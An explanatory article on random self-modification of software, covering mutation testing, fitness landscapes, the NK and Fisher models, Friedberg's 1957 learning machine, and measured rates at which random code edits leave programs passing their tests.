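# Random self-modification in software agents: why undirected code changes tend to break systems

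## What it means for a program to change itself at random

A computer stores a program in the same form as any other data, so a program that can write data can also write over its own instructions. Self-modification means a change that a running system makes to its own code, its settings or, if it contains a neural network, its weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes). IBM's SSEC, demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its own instructions. The Linux kernel still patches parts of its code at startup to suit the processor it runs on.

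In both of those cases a programmer worked out the change beforehand. In random self-modification, the system picks a place in its code and a change to make there without regard to whether the change will help. Researchers study such edits for practical reasons. Testers plant them in software to find out how much their tests catch, and others search among them for ones that fix bugs.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an outside tool, rather than the program itself, edits a copy of the program and then runs the copy. An edit has the same effect on the program's output whoever makes it. The difference matters when the edit changes the code that does the editing.

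A coding agent is a system, built around a language model, that does software work by reading files, editing them and running tests. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into assets (its memory, skills and tools), architecture (the ordinary code and workflow around the model) and model parameters (the weights). The agent modifies itself when a change to one of these persists and shapes how it handles later work. Fixing a bug in a customer's project changes none of them, so it doesn't count as self-modification.

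### Proposing, testing, deciding

Self-modification breaks down into three steps: something proposes an edit, something tests the edited version, and a rule decides whether the edited version replaces the one in use. Zhou and colleagues write this as a formula. If A(t) is the agent at round t and Ã(t+1) is the proposed new version, then

- A(t+1) = Ã(t+1) if the rule accepts the proposal;
- A(t+1) = A(t) otherwise.

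Automatic program repair uses a similar scheme called "generate-and-validate". Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program Transformation Landscapes for Automated Program Modification Using Gin*, describe it as transforming a program and then checking the result against a test suite. A test suite is a fixed set of checks on a program's behaviour, usually a list of inputs with their expected outputs.

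The word "random" describes only how a system proposes edits. The system could keep every random edit, or it could test each one and discard the failures. These two processes have very different results, so a claim about "random self-modification" is hard to assess without knowing which one it concerns.

Designers can also vary the testing and the deciding separately. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, adopts a change only after proving that it is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with trials on coding benchmarks. In their system, a new version joins an archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. The score affects how often the system later picks that version as a starting point. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement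 for Coding Agents* (2026), the system reads its own code, writes several hypotheses about what to improve, and builds a version for each from the same parent. A simple gate then checks whether each version runs, has the required interfaces and stays within the permitted scope. The proposals are deliberate rather than random, and this first check tests only validity, not performance.

### What "random" means here

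Biologists have already debated what it means for a change to be random. Merlin (2010) reports in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that they usually agree that genetic mutations occur by chance with respect to adaptation. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* distinguishes two senses of "random" that people often confuse. A mutation can be random with respect to fitness, meaning that it occurs regardless of whether it will benefit the organism. The other sense is that mutations are spread evenly across the genome, which is not the case.

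An edit operator is the rule that generates edits to a program, and no operator treats all conceivable changes alike. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) used three operators: copy a statement to a random place, delete a random statement, or swap two statements. Every statement in the edited program therefore already appeared somewhere in the original. The study also edited only code that the tests run, because an edit to untested code would pass the tests whatever its effect. These edits are far from evenly spread over all possible programs, but they are random in the sense that matters here, because nothing in how they are chosen predicts improvement.

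The operator used to change a program strongly affects how often the resulting variants pass its tests. For JUnit, a Java testing library, *Tailored Source Code Transformations to Synthesize Computationally Diverse Program Variants* (2014) reports pass rates from 2% to 24% across operators.

Random self-modification differs from two related kinds of change. Deliberate self-modifying code, like the Linux patching above, makes changes that a programmer planned. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the error, then moves it a little that way. The training examples are often chosen at random, but the direction of each change is calculated.

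Genetic programming is closer to random self-modification. It searches for programs by editing and recombining a population of them largely at random, then favouring the versions that score well, so the selection is not random. Usually a separate search program makes these changes and does not edit itself.

A language model that rewrites code makes directed edits, because it chooses each change based on a prediction that the change will help. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, for example, the agent first analyses logs of its own benchmark runs and then proposes a feature to add. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so two runs may produce different edits, but the edits are still directed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses "clonal mutation" for an edit that an agent makes to its own code based on its record on a single task, which is not a random mutation either in biology or in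 the sense above.

### One function, five edits

The following function, in the language Python, returns the largest of three whole numbers.

```python
def largest(a, b, c):
    m = a
    if b > m:
        m = b
    if c > m:
        m = c
    return m
```

The function stores the first number in m, replaces it if the second is greater, replaces it again if the third is greater still, and returns the result. The weak test suite has only two checks, that the inputs 3, 1, 2 should give 3 and that 1, 3, 2 should also give 3. The full suite adds a third, that 1, 2, 3 should give 3. Here are five small edits, each applied to the original function.

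| Edit | What happens | Weak suite | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `m = a` | Every call stops with an error | Fails | Fails |
| Change `c > m` to `c < m` | The answer is wrong unless c equals the larger of a and b | Fails | Fails |
| Change `b > m` to `b >= m` | The answer is right for every input | Passes | Passes |
| Delete the `if c > m` test and the line under it | The function ignores c and returns the larger of a and b | Passes | Fails |
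| Copy those two lines, so that they run twice | The answer is right, after one needless comparison | Passes | Passes |

A program's fitness is its score on the chosen measure of success. An edit is harmful if it lowers fitness, beneficial if it raises fitness, and neutral if the program still passes its whole test suite afterward. Deleting `m = a` is harmful on any sensible measure. The edit that makes the function ignore c is neutral under the weak suite but harmful under the full one.

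Whether an edit is harmful depends as much on how fitness is measured as on the tests. Duplicating the lines is neutral if fitness is the number of tests passed, but slightly harmful if fitness includes speed. In the second case, if the program already contains both copies, deleting one is beneficial.

None of the five edits to the original could be beneficial on the tests, because the function already passes all of them. The same is true of any program that passes its whole test suite. An improvement can only show up on a measure where the program falls short, such as its running time or a test that it fails. A program that passes every test can still be flawed. For example, a function that ignored its inputs and always returned 3 would pass the full suite above.

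The change from "greater than" to "greater or equal" is neutral in a different way. The two versions differ only when b equals m, and then the edited version replaces a number with the same number. *Mutation-based Testing*, a set of University of Washington course slides, has the same case for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where no test can detect the change from "less than" to "less or equal". The other three edits in the slides are wrong, but they all give the right answer on the input 1, 1, so a test suite with only that input would pass them.

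In mutation testing, an edited program is called a mutant. According to Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, a test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's result on that test differs from the original program's, and a mutant "survives" if no test kills it. An equivalent mutant gives the same output as the original on every possible input, so it survives every test suite. Jia and Harman also point out that no automatic method can find all equivalent mutants, because program equivalence is undecidable in general. A programmer can work out whether a mutant of a seven-line function is equivalent by reasoning about the code, but in a large system often has to settle for knowing that the mutant passed the tests.

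The share of random edits that count as neutral can depend heavily on the test suite. Schulte and colleagues made random source-code edits to bubble sort, a simple sorting program. About 27% of the edits were neutral under tests that covered all of the program's code and checked its output, compared with 84.8% under a suite that only required the program to compile and run without crashing.

Selection is keeping or copying variants according to their measured fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines it in biology as differential reproduction due to differential fitness. In software, it can simply mean running the full suite on each of the five versions above and discarding the three that fail. Selection creates no new variants, and it depends entirely on the fitness measure, so selection on the weak suite would keep the function that ignores c.

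### The main claim and the disputes around it

The defensible claim is that a random edit to a working program is much more likely to harm it than to improve it, and that damage accumulates when edits are not filtered.

Random edits can fix bugs as well as cause failures. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each program, which still passed a set of tests that did not cover the planted bugs. When they ran separate tests for the bugs, an average of 18.8 of the 5,000 variants fixed at least one. Roughly a third of random edits in the study were neutral, so making 5,000 neutral variants means discarding about 10,000 failures, or about 500 for every repair. This rough estimate shouldn't carry much weight, partly because it leaves out gains in speed and partly because the programs had planted bugs to fix.

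It also matters that the program is working to begin with, because a program with many faults can be improved in more ways. When the same team planted more bugs in one program, the number repaired by a set of 5,000 neutral variants rose almost in proportion.

Petke and colleagues found that 12–34% of single-statement edits left a program passing its tests, compared with 2–6% of sequences of five edits. The pass rate falls steeply as edits accumulate, but less steeply than it would if each edit's effect were independent. In that case, even with a 34% chance of passing per edit, only about 0.5% of five-edit sequences would pass.

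A program can accumulate many random edits and still pass its tests if each failing edit is discarded. Schulte's team took a sorting program of under 200 lines of assembly code, made random edits one at a time, tested after each, and kept only the versions that passed. They ended with 100 variants, each 250 edits away from the original. All of them passed because the filter removed any that didn't, but the experiment also showed that passing edits never ran out.

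The claim is weaker than the common belief that nearly any random change will break software. Schulte's team reject that belief outright, citing their neutral edits. The neutral share depends partly on which variants are counted. In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), 23,445 of 180,207 random variants passed their tests, which is 13% of all variants but 24% of the 98,225 that compiled.

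Researchers also disagree about what a surviving edit means. The work that Jia and Harman survey treats a survivor either as equivalent to the original or as a sign that the suite needs another test. Schulte's team object that a specification usually has many correct implementations that are not equivalent. In their example, which is close to the function above, one program finds the smallest of three numbers in an array by comparing them directly, while another sorts the array and returns the first entry. Both are correct for three numbers. They can differ on an array of four, but the specification does not cover that case, so a test that told them apart would add a requirement that nobody asked for. This seems right, but it gives no assurance about any particular survivor. For example, the function that ignores c also survives until somebody writes the third test.

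## Why few of the possible edits are improvements

Random edits rarely help, and the usual explanation is that a program can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right.

1. The number of possible programs is enormous.
2. Only a tiny share of them do any given job.
3. A program that works already belongs to that share.
4. A random edit is blind to the job.
5. So a random edit to a working program will probably give a program that does the job worse or not at all, and will hardly ever give one that does it better.

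According to *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* (1994), Thomas Ray's first program for Tierra, his simulated world of self-copying programs, had 82 instructions, each drawn from a set of 32 and coded in five bits. That makes 410 bits, so there are 2^410 possible programs of that length, or about 2.6 × 10^123.

The share of suitable routines depends on the job. Howard Campaigne's *Some Experiments in Machine Learning* (*Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference*, 1959) provides an early estimate. In one series of runs, Campaigne's computer wrote a short routine at random, tried it, and wrote an entirely new one after every failure. The job was to move a word of data from one place in memory to another, and it took about 2,500 errors to get a success. That puts the share of suitable routines at very roughly 1 in 2,500, for about the simplest job a computer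 can do. In another comparison, Campaigne stored the word in two places and accepted a copy from either. The median number of trials fell from 5,800 to 2,600, about what we would expect if twice as many routines counted as right.

Far fewer of the possible routines can do a harder job. If 1 in 2,500 routines does one task, and 1 in 2,500 does a second, unrelated task, then only about 1 in 6 million does both.

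If a mutation operator chooses edits without regard to their effects and is equally likely to make any of them, the chance that an edit is an improvement equals the fraction of possible edits that are improvements. This need not hold for directed edits, because they are chosen for their expected effects.

A random edit to a program that already works is more likely to break something than improve it. If the program passes 99 of its 100 tests, an edit can fix only one test but could break any of the other 99.

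### Several bugs at once

Apart from its name, the function `largest` consists of 30 tokens, the words and symbols that Python treats as single units. If an operator can replace any token with one of 11 others, it can make 30 × 11 = 330 different edits. If a programmer has typed `c < m` instead of `c > m`, and exactly one of those edits repairs the function, a random edit has a 1 in 330 chance of fixing the bug.

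Now suppose that both comparisons are the wrong way round:

```python
def largest(a, b, c):
    m = a
    if b < m:
        m = b
    if c < m:
        m = c
    return m
```

This version returns the smallest of the three numbers, and no single replacement will repair it. The 30 positions form 435 pairs, and each pair allows 11 × 11 combinations of new tokens, so there are 52,635 double replacements, of which we again assume exactly one is correct. If five tokens are wrong, the operator has to produce the one correct fivefold replacement out of about 2.3 × 10^10.

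Those odds apply only if a single edit has to make all the corrections. If the tests detect each correction separately and the system keeps it, finding them all takes far fewer attempts.

| Wrong tokens | Possible edits of that many tokens | Average tries if one edit must fix everything | Average tries if the system can keep each fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| 2 | 52,635 | 52,635 | 495 |
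| 5 | about 2.3 × 10^10 | about 2.3 × 10^10 | about 750 |

The last column adds up the average number of tries needed to find each fix, one at a time. With five wrong tokens, 5 of the 330 possible replacements fix something, so the first fix takes 66 tries on average. The next takes 82.5, rising to 330 for the last. If the fixes had to be found together, the odds against success would multiply instead of the waits adding up. The same arithmetic matters in 4-Parity, a bug-fixing test that researchers have used to compare language models with random edits.

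Early attempts to generate programs at random faced this problem. *A General Compiler Capable of Learning* (Arnold, 1958) proposed translating a program into another computer's language by composing random programs in that language until one gave the same output as the original on the same data. The generator chose every instruction with equal probability, so every program of a given length was equally likely. Arnold saw that the expected running times would be excessive, so he planned to split each program into parts and test them separately.

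If each instruction in a ten-instruction program can be any of 32, there are 1.1 × 10^15 possible programs. Suppose only one is right. Searching for each five-instruction half separately leaves about 34 million candidates per half. This makes the search about 17 million times smaller, but it requires a test that can tell whether half a program is right.

### Why it matters that the edit starts from a working program

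The counting argument, as it stands, faces a serious objection. It relies on good programs being rare among all possible programs, but a random edit makes a small change to a program that already works. Flipping one bit of Ray's first Tierra program can produce only 410 of the 2.6 × 10^123 programs of that length, and good programs could be more common among those 410 than in the whole set.

Measurements of real software support the objection. If the programs one edit away from a working program were no better than programs picked at random, almost no edit would be neutral, but Petke and colleagues measured pass rates far higher than that would predict. The relevant count therefore includes only the programs that a single edit can reach.

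A fitness landscape describes that neighbourhood. It consists of the set of possible programs, a rule for which programs are one edit apart, and a fitness value for each program. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea for genes in 1932. If fitness is pictured as height, a program is on a local peak when none of its neighbours is higher, and a plateau is a connected group of programs with the same fitness. A landscape with many local peaks and deep valleys between them is rugged. The comparison to a mountain range helps only up to a point, because a walker has just a few directions to choose from, while a program can have hundreds of neighbours.

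Ruggedness arises when the effect of one edit depends on whether another is already in place. This happens with the version of `largest` that has both comparisons reversed. Here are its scores on the full suite of three tests as someone corrects it.

| Version | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Both comparisons reversed | 0 of 3 |
| Only the comparison with b corrected | 0 of 3 |
| Only the comparison with c corrected | 1 of 3 |
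| Both corrected | 3 of 3 |

Correcting the comparison with `b` makes two more tests pass if it is the second correction made, but none if it is the first. A system that keeps only edits that raise the score would therefore discard this correction if it tried it first. It could also keep an edit that adds an error. Changing the last line of the faulty version to `return a` raises the score from 0 to 1, because the first number is the largest in one of the tests, but the function then has three wrong tokens instead of two.

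The version that ignores c is stuck in a different way. It passes two of the three tests, and replacing one of its tokens with another token from the function never makes it pass all three, so it is at a local peak for that kind of edit.

The program is no longer stuck if an operator that copies statements is added. The first edit copies the `if b > m` statement with the line under it, the second changes the copied `b > m` to `c > m`, and the third changes the copied `m = b` to `m = c`. The first two edits leave the score on a plateau at 2, so the tests don't show that they were worth making, and the third raises it to 3. Whether a program is stuck therefore depends on the edit operator as well as on the program.

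### The NK model and interaction between edits

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, devised the NK model in the 1980s to study how interaction makes a fitness landscape rugged. Applied to software, the model represents a program as N settings, each on or off. The program's fitness is the average of the settings' contributions. Each setting's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other settings, and the model assigns a separate random value to each combination of those K + 1 states. An edit flips one setting.

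With K = 0, the settings don't interact. Each has a better and a worse position regardless of the others, so there is exactly one peak, and any sequence of improving flips leads to it. Even in this case, improvements become scarce as the program gets better. With 20 settings, a random starting point has about ten in the wrong position, so about half of the possible flips help. When only one setting is still wrong, 1 of the 20 possible flips helps and the other 19 do harm.

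At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every setting affects the contribution of every other. One flip then replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so a program's fitness gives no information about its neighbours' fitness. A combination is a local peak if it is the highest in a group of N + 1, made up of itself and its N neighbours. Since each member of the group is equally likely to be the highest, the chance is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of local peaks is

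2^N / (N + 1).

For N = 20 that comes to about 49,900 local peaks among 1,048,576 combinations, and only one of them is the best.

A search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck on such a landscape. From a random start, about half of all combinations are better. Each randomly chosen improvement roughly halves that share, so after five improvements only about 1 combination in 64 is better, and the 20 neighbours usually include none of those. With K = 0, the same kind of search makes about ten improvements and always reaches the best combination.

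Most programs must lie between these extremes. Many pairs of edits to a large program don't interact at all, because they affect unrelated features. Other pairs interact so strongly that either edit alone breaks the program. Renaming a function breaks every call to it, and so does changing the calls without renaming the function, but making both changes together does no harm. An operator that makes one of these changes at a time has to pass through a version of the program that doesn't run.

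The basic NK model also leaves out neutral edits, which are common in code. Its contributions are random numbers from a continuous range, so two combinations practically never have exactly the same fitness, and the model has no plateaus.

### Fisher's geometric model and the size of an edit

The geometric model that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 offers another way to relate random change to improvement. It represents an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. A single point in the space is best, and fitness falls steadily with distance from it. The organism starts at distance z from the best point, and a mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction. The mutation is an improvement if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

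Let θ be the angle between the move and the direction of the best point. The square of the new distance is

z² + r² − 2zr cos θ,

which is less than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space with many dimensions, a random move is almost entirely sideways, and cos θ is close to a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance of improvement is therefore about

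1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

With n = 100 and z = 1, a move of length 0.1 has a 31% chance of being an improvement, and a move of length 0.4 has a 2.3% chance. The chance approaches 50% for very small moves, because they are about as likely to go towards the best point as away from it. Larger moves do worse because a long sideways step also increases the distance from that point. Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope, where a tiny random turn of the controls has about an even chance of sharpening the image and a large one has almost none.

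The chance of improvement also depends on the starting distance, z, and the number of dimensions. If the move stays at 0.1 but starts four times closer, at z = 0.25, the chance drops from 31% to 2.3%. The closer a system is to the best it can be, the fewer random changes help; the counting argument led to the same conclusion about working programs. If z stays at 1 but the number of dimensions rises to 10,000, the chance falls to about 3 in 10 million. A more complicated system therefore needs smaller changes to keep the same odds.

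In Fisher's model, smaller random changes are more likely to be improvements, but code fits the model badly. The formula assumes that smaller changes have smaller effects, which is often untrue of edits to code. Turning `>` into `<` can reverse what a function does, while deleting a thousand lines that never run does not change the program's behavior. There is no general way to halve the effect of an edit. The model also assumes one best point, whereas a job usually has many correct programs, some of them very different from each other. It leaves almost no room for neutral edits, since practically every move changes the distance to that point. A timeout or a cache size fits the model better, at least while small adjustments have small effects.

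So the even odds for very small moves don't apply to code. The model is still useful for showing that being near a good design is not enough by itself, because the size of the change matters relative to how much is left to gain.

### Friedberg's learning machine

The first well-known attempt to produce a program by randomly changing its instructions ran into plateaus. Richard Friedberg, then a medical student at Harvard, made the attempt on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* describes a setup with a simulated computer named Herman, a "teacher" and a "learner". Friedberg told the paper that the machine had solved its problems but that he wasn't satisfied with how it had done so.

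Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gives a fuller account. Herman's programs had 64 instructions. A typical task was to store the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) in a given place. The system started with random instructions, ran the program and noted whether it succeeded. Each success made the instructions then in place more likely to appear in later trials. The idea was to find good instructions for each position more or less independently.

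The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but by Minsky's account it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. According to Campaigne, it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. In the abstract of *Some Experiments in Machine Learning*, he adds that a task made up of two tasks this hard would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time. That estimate assumes the machine has to get both parts right at once, as in the table of bugs above.

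Friedberg's machine learned from its successes, yet it did worse than drawing 64 new instructions at random for each trial. Minsky attributed much of this to what he and Oliver Selfridge had called the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. In difficult problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one, so a plot of performance would be mostly flat. A search that takes small steps across a flat area learns almost nothing from each trial. Changing one instruction of a failing program in Friedberg's machine mostly gave another failing program that was nearly the same, while drawing 64 new instructions gave an independent chance of success every time.

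The objection to the counting argument also depends heavily on the starting point, because an edit keeps nearly everything that made the original program work or fail completely.

Campaigne tried three ways of making the changes. Rewriting the whole routine after each failure led to about 2,500 errors before a success. Rewriting the instructions one at a time, in turn, took about 6,000 trials. The slowest method took more than 100,000 trials. It chose which instruction to change using "success numbers", which went up with each success and down with each failure, much as in Friedberg's machine.

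The difference between rewriting everything and rewriting one instruction may be modest. In another set of his runs, about 38% of trials gave the right answer by accident, without the routine having learned the task. If that rate applied here, 6,000 trials would contain only about 3,700 errors. The numbers also vary a lot from run to run, and in one set of repeated experiments the slowest took 160 times as long as the fastest. But neither accidental successes nor this variation comes close to explaining the result for success numbers, which were supposed to speed up learning.

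In *A Learning Machine: Part II*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared machines with and without the scoring of individual instructions and concluded that scoring can help learning. Minsky disagreed about the improvements to Friedberg's machine. Even with them, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine was still a little worse than chance. He thought the changes had helped only by making the steps larger, which made the search more random and so brought it closer to chance.

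Both findings can be true, because scoring may well have helped this machine compared with the same machine without it. But Minsky chose the right comparison for judging whether feedback was guiding the search towards better programs, because a search that does no better than drawing programs at random gives no evidence that its guidance helps.

Minsky also pointed to a problem of assigning credit. When a program of 64 instructions succeeds, it does so because groups of instructions work together, and rewarding each instruction separately misses this. Campaigne similarly wrote that a line of code is not itself a unit. He suggested building each trial from parts of two successful ones, hoping that the number of trials needed for a complex job would be the sum of the numbers needed for each requirement rather than their product.

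Friedberg and colleagues report that it helped to divide problems into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty. According to Minsky, this successful demonstration used no reinforcement. Testing each part separately gives credit for partial progress that a single test of the whole program would miss.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorems don't settle it

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, all search methods perform equally well on average across every possible assignment of fitness to a finite set of candidates, provided that no method tests the same candidate twice. This might seem to prove that few of the possible edits are improvements.

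Suppose a program has three versions, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails. Suppose also that all eight possible combinations of results are equally likely. If A passes, four combinations remain. B passes in two of them and C passes in two, so on average it makes no difference which one is tested next, even if B is one edit away from A and C shares nothing with it. Under this assumption, a version's similarity to a working program doesn't help predict whether it will pass.

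But in real software, similarity to a working program matters a great deal. B has most of A's code and will often behave the same way, which is why a substantial share of edits are neutral. The theorems average over all landscapes, whether or not similarity matters in them, and the overwhelming majority are structureless, like the NK model's at K = N − 1. There is no reason to think the programs people write and test give a representative sample of these landscapes.

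The theorems also aren't specific to random edits. On that same average, an expert programmer choosing versions to test would do no better than someone choosing at random, and a method that deliberately moved to worse versions would do as well as one that moved to better ones. If this were a reason to reject random edits, it would be a reason to reject every other kind too. The theorems also compare search methods, whereas the claim about random edits is about what share of a working program's neighbours are better than it is.

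A search needs some match between its moves and the landscape to do better than chance. Minsky made a related point in 1961, arguing that a device that can pick the better of two attempts is no improvement on exhaustive search unless something also connects good attempts to others worth trying. For a random edit, the only such connection is that the new program is close to the old one. How much that closeness helps depends on the program, the operator and the tests, and measuring it requires making the edits and running the resulting programs.

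## How often random edits break real software

Edsger Dijkstra (1988) made a serious argument that software is fragile in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, based on the difference between digital and analogue devices. He observed that people grow up with devices that respond gradually. Pressing a pencil slightly harder gives a slightly thicker line, and a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune. In a program, however, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. Dijkstra concluded that programs have no meaningful measure of distance on which small changes have small effects, and that they never will.

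Dijkstra thought this also undermined ordinary ways of testing. If a hammer works on the smallest and largest nails in a range, we can trust it with the sizes in between. But a program that is right for the inputs 1 and 100 may still be wrong for 50. He wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that a program has none.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, made a similar argument after resigning from a panel that advised the US government on software for missile defence. Engineers can trust an analogue system because continuous functions describe it, so a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. They can trust a digital system with few states by testing every state. Computer hardware has too many states to test them all, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively.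 Software has far more states and very little repetition, so none of these methods works. Parnas added that even minor changes to the software in military aircraft require extensive ground tests and then flight tests.

Both men described what a small change can do, but neither estimated how often small changes do harm. Their arguments don't rule out that many are harmless.

### Edits to 22 programs

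Schulte and colleagues define a program's mutational robustness as the share of random edits that are neutral. They count variants that don't compile as failures.

The study covered 22 programs totaling over 150,000 lines of code. Fourteen were ordinary systems programs, such as the text-search tool grep and the web server lighttpd. Four came from the Siemens benchmarks, a collection that testing researchers have used for years, and four were short sorting programs.

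The team applied the copy, delete and swap operators at two levels. Source-level edits acted on whole C statements, along with anything nested inside them, so one deletion could remove an entire loop. Assembly-level edits acted on single processor instructions, and one C statement corresponds to about three of these. The team made at least 200 variants of each program with each operator at each level. When several source edits produced the same optimised assembly code, the team counted them once so that trivial rearrangements wouldn't inflate the result.

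On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral, with 33.9% at the source level and 39.6% at the assembly level. The other 63% or so produced programs that didn't compile, failed at least one test or ran for far too long. The lowest neutral rate for any of the 22 programs was 21.2%.

Weak tests could in principle explain all the neutral edits, so the team compared programs whose tests differed greatly in quality. Coverage here means the share of a program's statements that its tests run.

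| Programs | Tests per program | Coverage | Neutral edits, average | Neutral edits, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | 10 | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| Siemens (4) | 1,608 to 13,494 | 82% to 96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| Systems (14) | 5 to 360 | 38% on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

Even with thousands of carefully built tests, well over a quarter of the edits passed. Schulte's team concluded that robustness is an inherent property of software and doesn't depend strongly on the program or the tests. But in the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1% of assembly edits were neutral under one test suite and 72.3% under another, with the same operators. The team's data therefore support only the weaker claim that poor testing can't account for all of the robustness.

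There are other reasons not to rely on the exact average. Seven of the 14 systems programs have a source-level figure of exactly 33.3%, which would be unlikely if the measurements were independent. Other software can also fall below the lowest figure. When the team compiled sorting programs from several languages, only 11.4% of the edits to a quicksort written in OCaml were neutral.

Later work suggests that this result is about right, though perhaps a little high. The 12–34% pass rates that Petke and colleagues found for single-statement edits came from ten Java programs of up to 500,000 lines. In the large Java study from 2019, 13% of all variants passed. Overall, roughly one in eight to two in five random edits to statements seem to leave a program passing its tests, depending on the program, the operator and the tests. Petke's team also looked for a property of code that would predict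 which parts tolerate edits best, but found no strong correlation with any measure they tried.

### Why an edit can leave the output unchanged

An edit changes a program's output only if the edited code runs, the edit alters a value or the path the program takes, and that difference reaches the output. Testing researchers call these stages execution, infection and propagation. An edit that changes the output still counts as neutral if the tests don't check the part that changed.

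Schulte's team examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and judged all of them to be correct sorting programs. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, which the specification left open. Ten changed internal values without affecting the answer, for instance by reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and six did redundant work. One of the rest had lost an optimisation. This is good evidence that neutral edits can be harmless, but sorting has an unusually simple specification, so we can't infer that the same share would be harmless in a web server.

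Differences can also disappear while a program runs. For example, when the function `largest` is given the inputs 1, 2, 3, `m` holds 2 just before the last comparison. If something changes `m` to 0 or to minus a million, the function still returns 3, because 3 is still greater and replaces whatever `m` held.

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, calls this failed disruption propagation and attributes it to loss of information. Addition turns two numbers into one, so 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both become 8, and no later step in the program can recover the original pair from the result. Multiplying by zero destroys even more, because the result is zero whatever the other number is. Nearly every operation in a program loses some information this way, and an error that exists only in the lost part has no further effect.

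Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often this happens. He used genetic programming to evolve programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence. Each program was a tree of operations, in which each operation passed its result to the one above and the top one gave the answer. Langdon did ten runs of 1,000 generations each and took one program from each run. He then went through each program one operation at a time, replacing that operation's result with a random whole number and letting the calculation continue.

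In one experiment on ten programs, each of their 487,186 operations and constants was replaced on each of 20 inputs, for a total of 9,743,720 replacements. The output stayed the same 99.7% of the time. The chance of an error reaching the output fell by 18% to 28% with each extra level of nesting, so 14 to 23 levels reduced it a hundredfold.

Langdon also tried adding 1 to each result, which had almost exactly the same effect as replacing the result with a random number. Dijkstra's point about size therefore holds here, since the size of a change was practically no help in predicting the size of its effect. But most changes of either kind had no effect, which is not what people would expect if software were fragile.

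The 99.7% figure doesn't apply to edits in ordinary code. Langdon changed values during a run and left the code as it was. His programs had also evolved without any limit on size, and such programs tend to accumulate code that contributes little. In the smallest program, 7.5% of the 771 operations and constants could affect an output, compared with about 0.1% of the 131,159 in the largest. In all ten programs, a change could affect the output only through a single operation at the top.

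*Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024) describes random edits to a program closer to ordinary software, the image processor VIPS, which is written in C. Over 53% of the edited versions compiled and gave identical output, but in only about 10% did the edit disturb the program's internal state without the disturbance reaching the output. If both figures are shares of all the edited versions, most of the harmless edits must have been in code that didn't run or had no effect when it did. Leaving aside errors that the software detected, almost no change more than 30 function calls deep affected the output.

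### What a neutral edit is worth

In mutation testing, an edit that passes the tests is usually a problem. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mutation analysis, which measures how many mutants a test suite detects, from mutation testing, which also gives developers the undetected mutants as goals for writing better tests. Equivalent mutants are useless as goals, so Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues worked on identifying and suppressing them in Java programs (*Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, 2024).

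Equivalent mutants account for only some of the neutral edits. Schulte's team collected rates from four earlier mutation-testing papers, in which 6% to 10% of mutants were equivalent. Those rates shouldn't be subtracted from 36.8%, because the papers used different operators, but the bubble-sort variants also support the claim. At most 6 of the 35 could have been equivalent to the original. Since about 27% of source edits to bubble sort were neutral, equivalent ones would make up no more than about 5% of all edits.

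Experience in industry also suggests that many mutants aren't worth writing a test for. Developers at Google initially classified 85% of the mutants reported to them as unproductive, meaning that they were trivially equivalent to the original code or that a test to detect them wouldn't improve the test suite. One such mutant changes a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16. The list grows as needed, so the program still gives the right answers. A developer could write a test that checks the capacity, but it would mainly hinder developers who later had a good reason to change the capacity.

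Neutral edits are not generally improvements, but a few do help. Schulte's team planted bugs in 11 programs, and in eight of them at least one of the 5,000 neutral variants fixed a bug that it had not been tested for.

That is a striking result for blind edits, but the gains were very uneven. The variants fixed 12 of the 55 planted bugs. Of the 207 variants that fixed anything, 176 came from just three programs, and two other programs had one each. Generating as many as 20,000 variants didn't help, which suggests that single edits of this kind couldn't fix the remaining bugs. One of those bugs was a call to the wrong function. Fixing it would have required copying the right call, with exactly the right parameters, from elsewhere in the program.

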